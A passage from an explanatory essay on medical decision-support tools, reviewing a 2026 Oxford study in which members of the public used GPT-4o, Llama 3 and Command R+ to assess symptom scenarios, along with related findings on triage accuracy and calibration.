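Errors in diagnosis and treatment were more common under the more serious colours, so the colours were informative. But visits with a green tick still had a diagnostic error one time in five and a treatment error one time in three. An officer who takes green to mean that all is well will miss many problems, which is the error of omission that earlier experiments found in pilots. Errors in the choice of tests were unrelated to the colour. Some of the errors under green may only reflect strict reviewers, since the physicians often disagreed with each other.

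The sepsis scores show that calibration can also depend on where a model is used. Epic's model could be tuned to each hospital because each had thousands of recorded outcomes. People can ask a general language model for advice anywhere, and usually no one records how the case turned out.

### Patients who ask a language model

People without medical training have the most to gain from an adviser that accepts plain language. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a study led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested such advisers with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They had to decide what level of care the person needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they suspected. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and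 the rest used whatever they normally would at home, most often an internet search.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model given the whole scenario chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Fewer than 34.5% of the participants who used a language model named a relevant condition. Those who used their own methods had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. No group chose the right level of care much more than 44% of the time, and using a model made no significant difference to that choice.

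The model's accuracy was about 26 points lower in conversation than when it was given the full scenario, mainly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant supplied more later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

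At least another 34 points were lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct. Participants named 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions. QMR's users had the same problem with its long lists, but they were doctors and had medical training to help them choose.

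Pathfinder's 1997 trial had already shown that users can reach wrong conclusions even when a program reasons well from a description. Here the user decides which findings to mention as well as how to describe them. A doctor taking a history asks about things a patient would not think to mention. Penda's tool does some of this by flagging missing vital signs.

Tests without real people did not reveal the problem. The models' scores on medical exam questions hardly predicted how well people did when using the models. The researchers also had a language model play the patient, and it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. The scenarios also have a weakness, since someone who reads about a headache may describe it less fully than someone who has one, although a frightened patient may describe it worse.

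The study ran from August to October 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. But the models in the study already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given all the facts, so more medical knowledge could add only a few percentage points. A newer model would help mainly by asking better questions and making its conclusion harder to overlook.

Even with the full scenario, the models often chose the wrong level of care, and this improved little over at least one generation of models. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested models on psychiatric cases with four levels of urgency. In one version of the test, GPT-4o chose the right level in 42.0% of cases and GPT-5, its successor from 2025, in 45.5%. Both recognised all 28 emergencies, but they usually treated milder cases as more urgent than they were. Such caution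 may suit a person alone at night but not a crowded emergency department, depending on the harm of a missed emergency and of a needless visit. The developers of these models have not published a figure for either harm.
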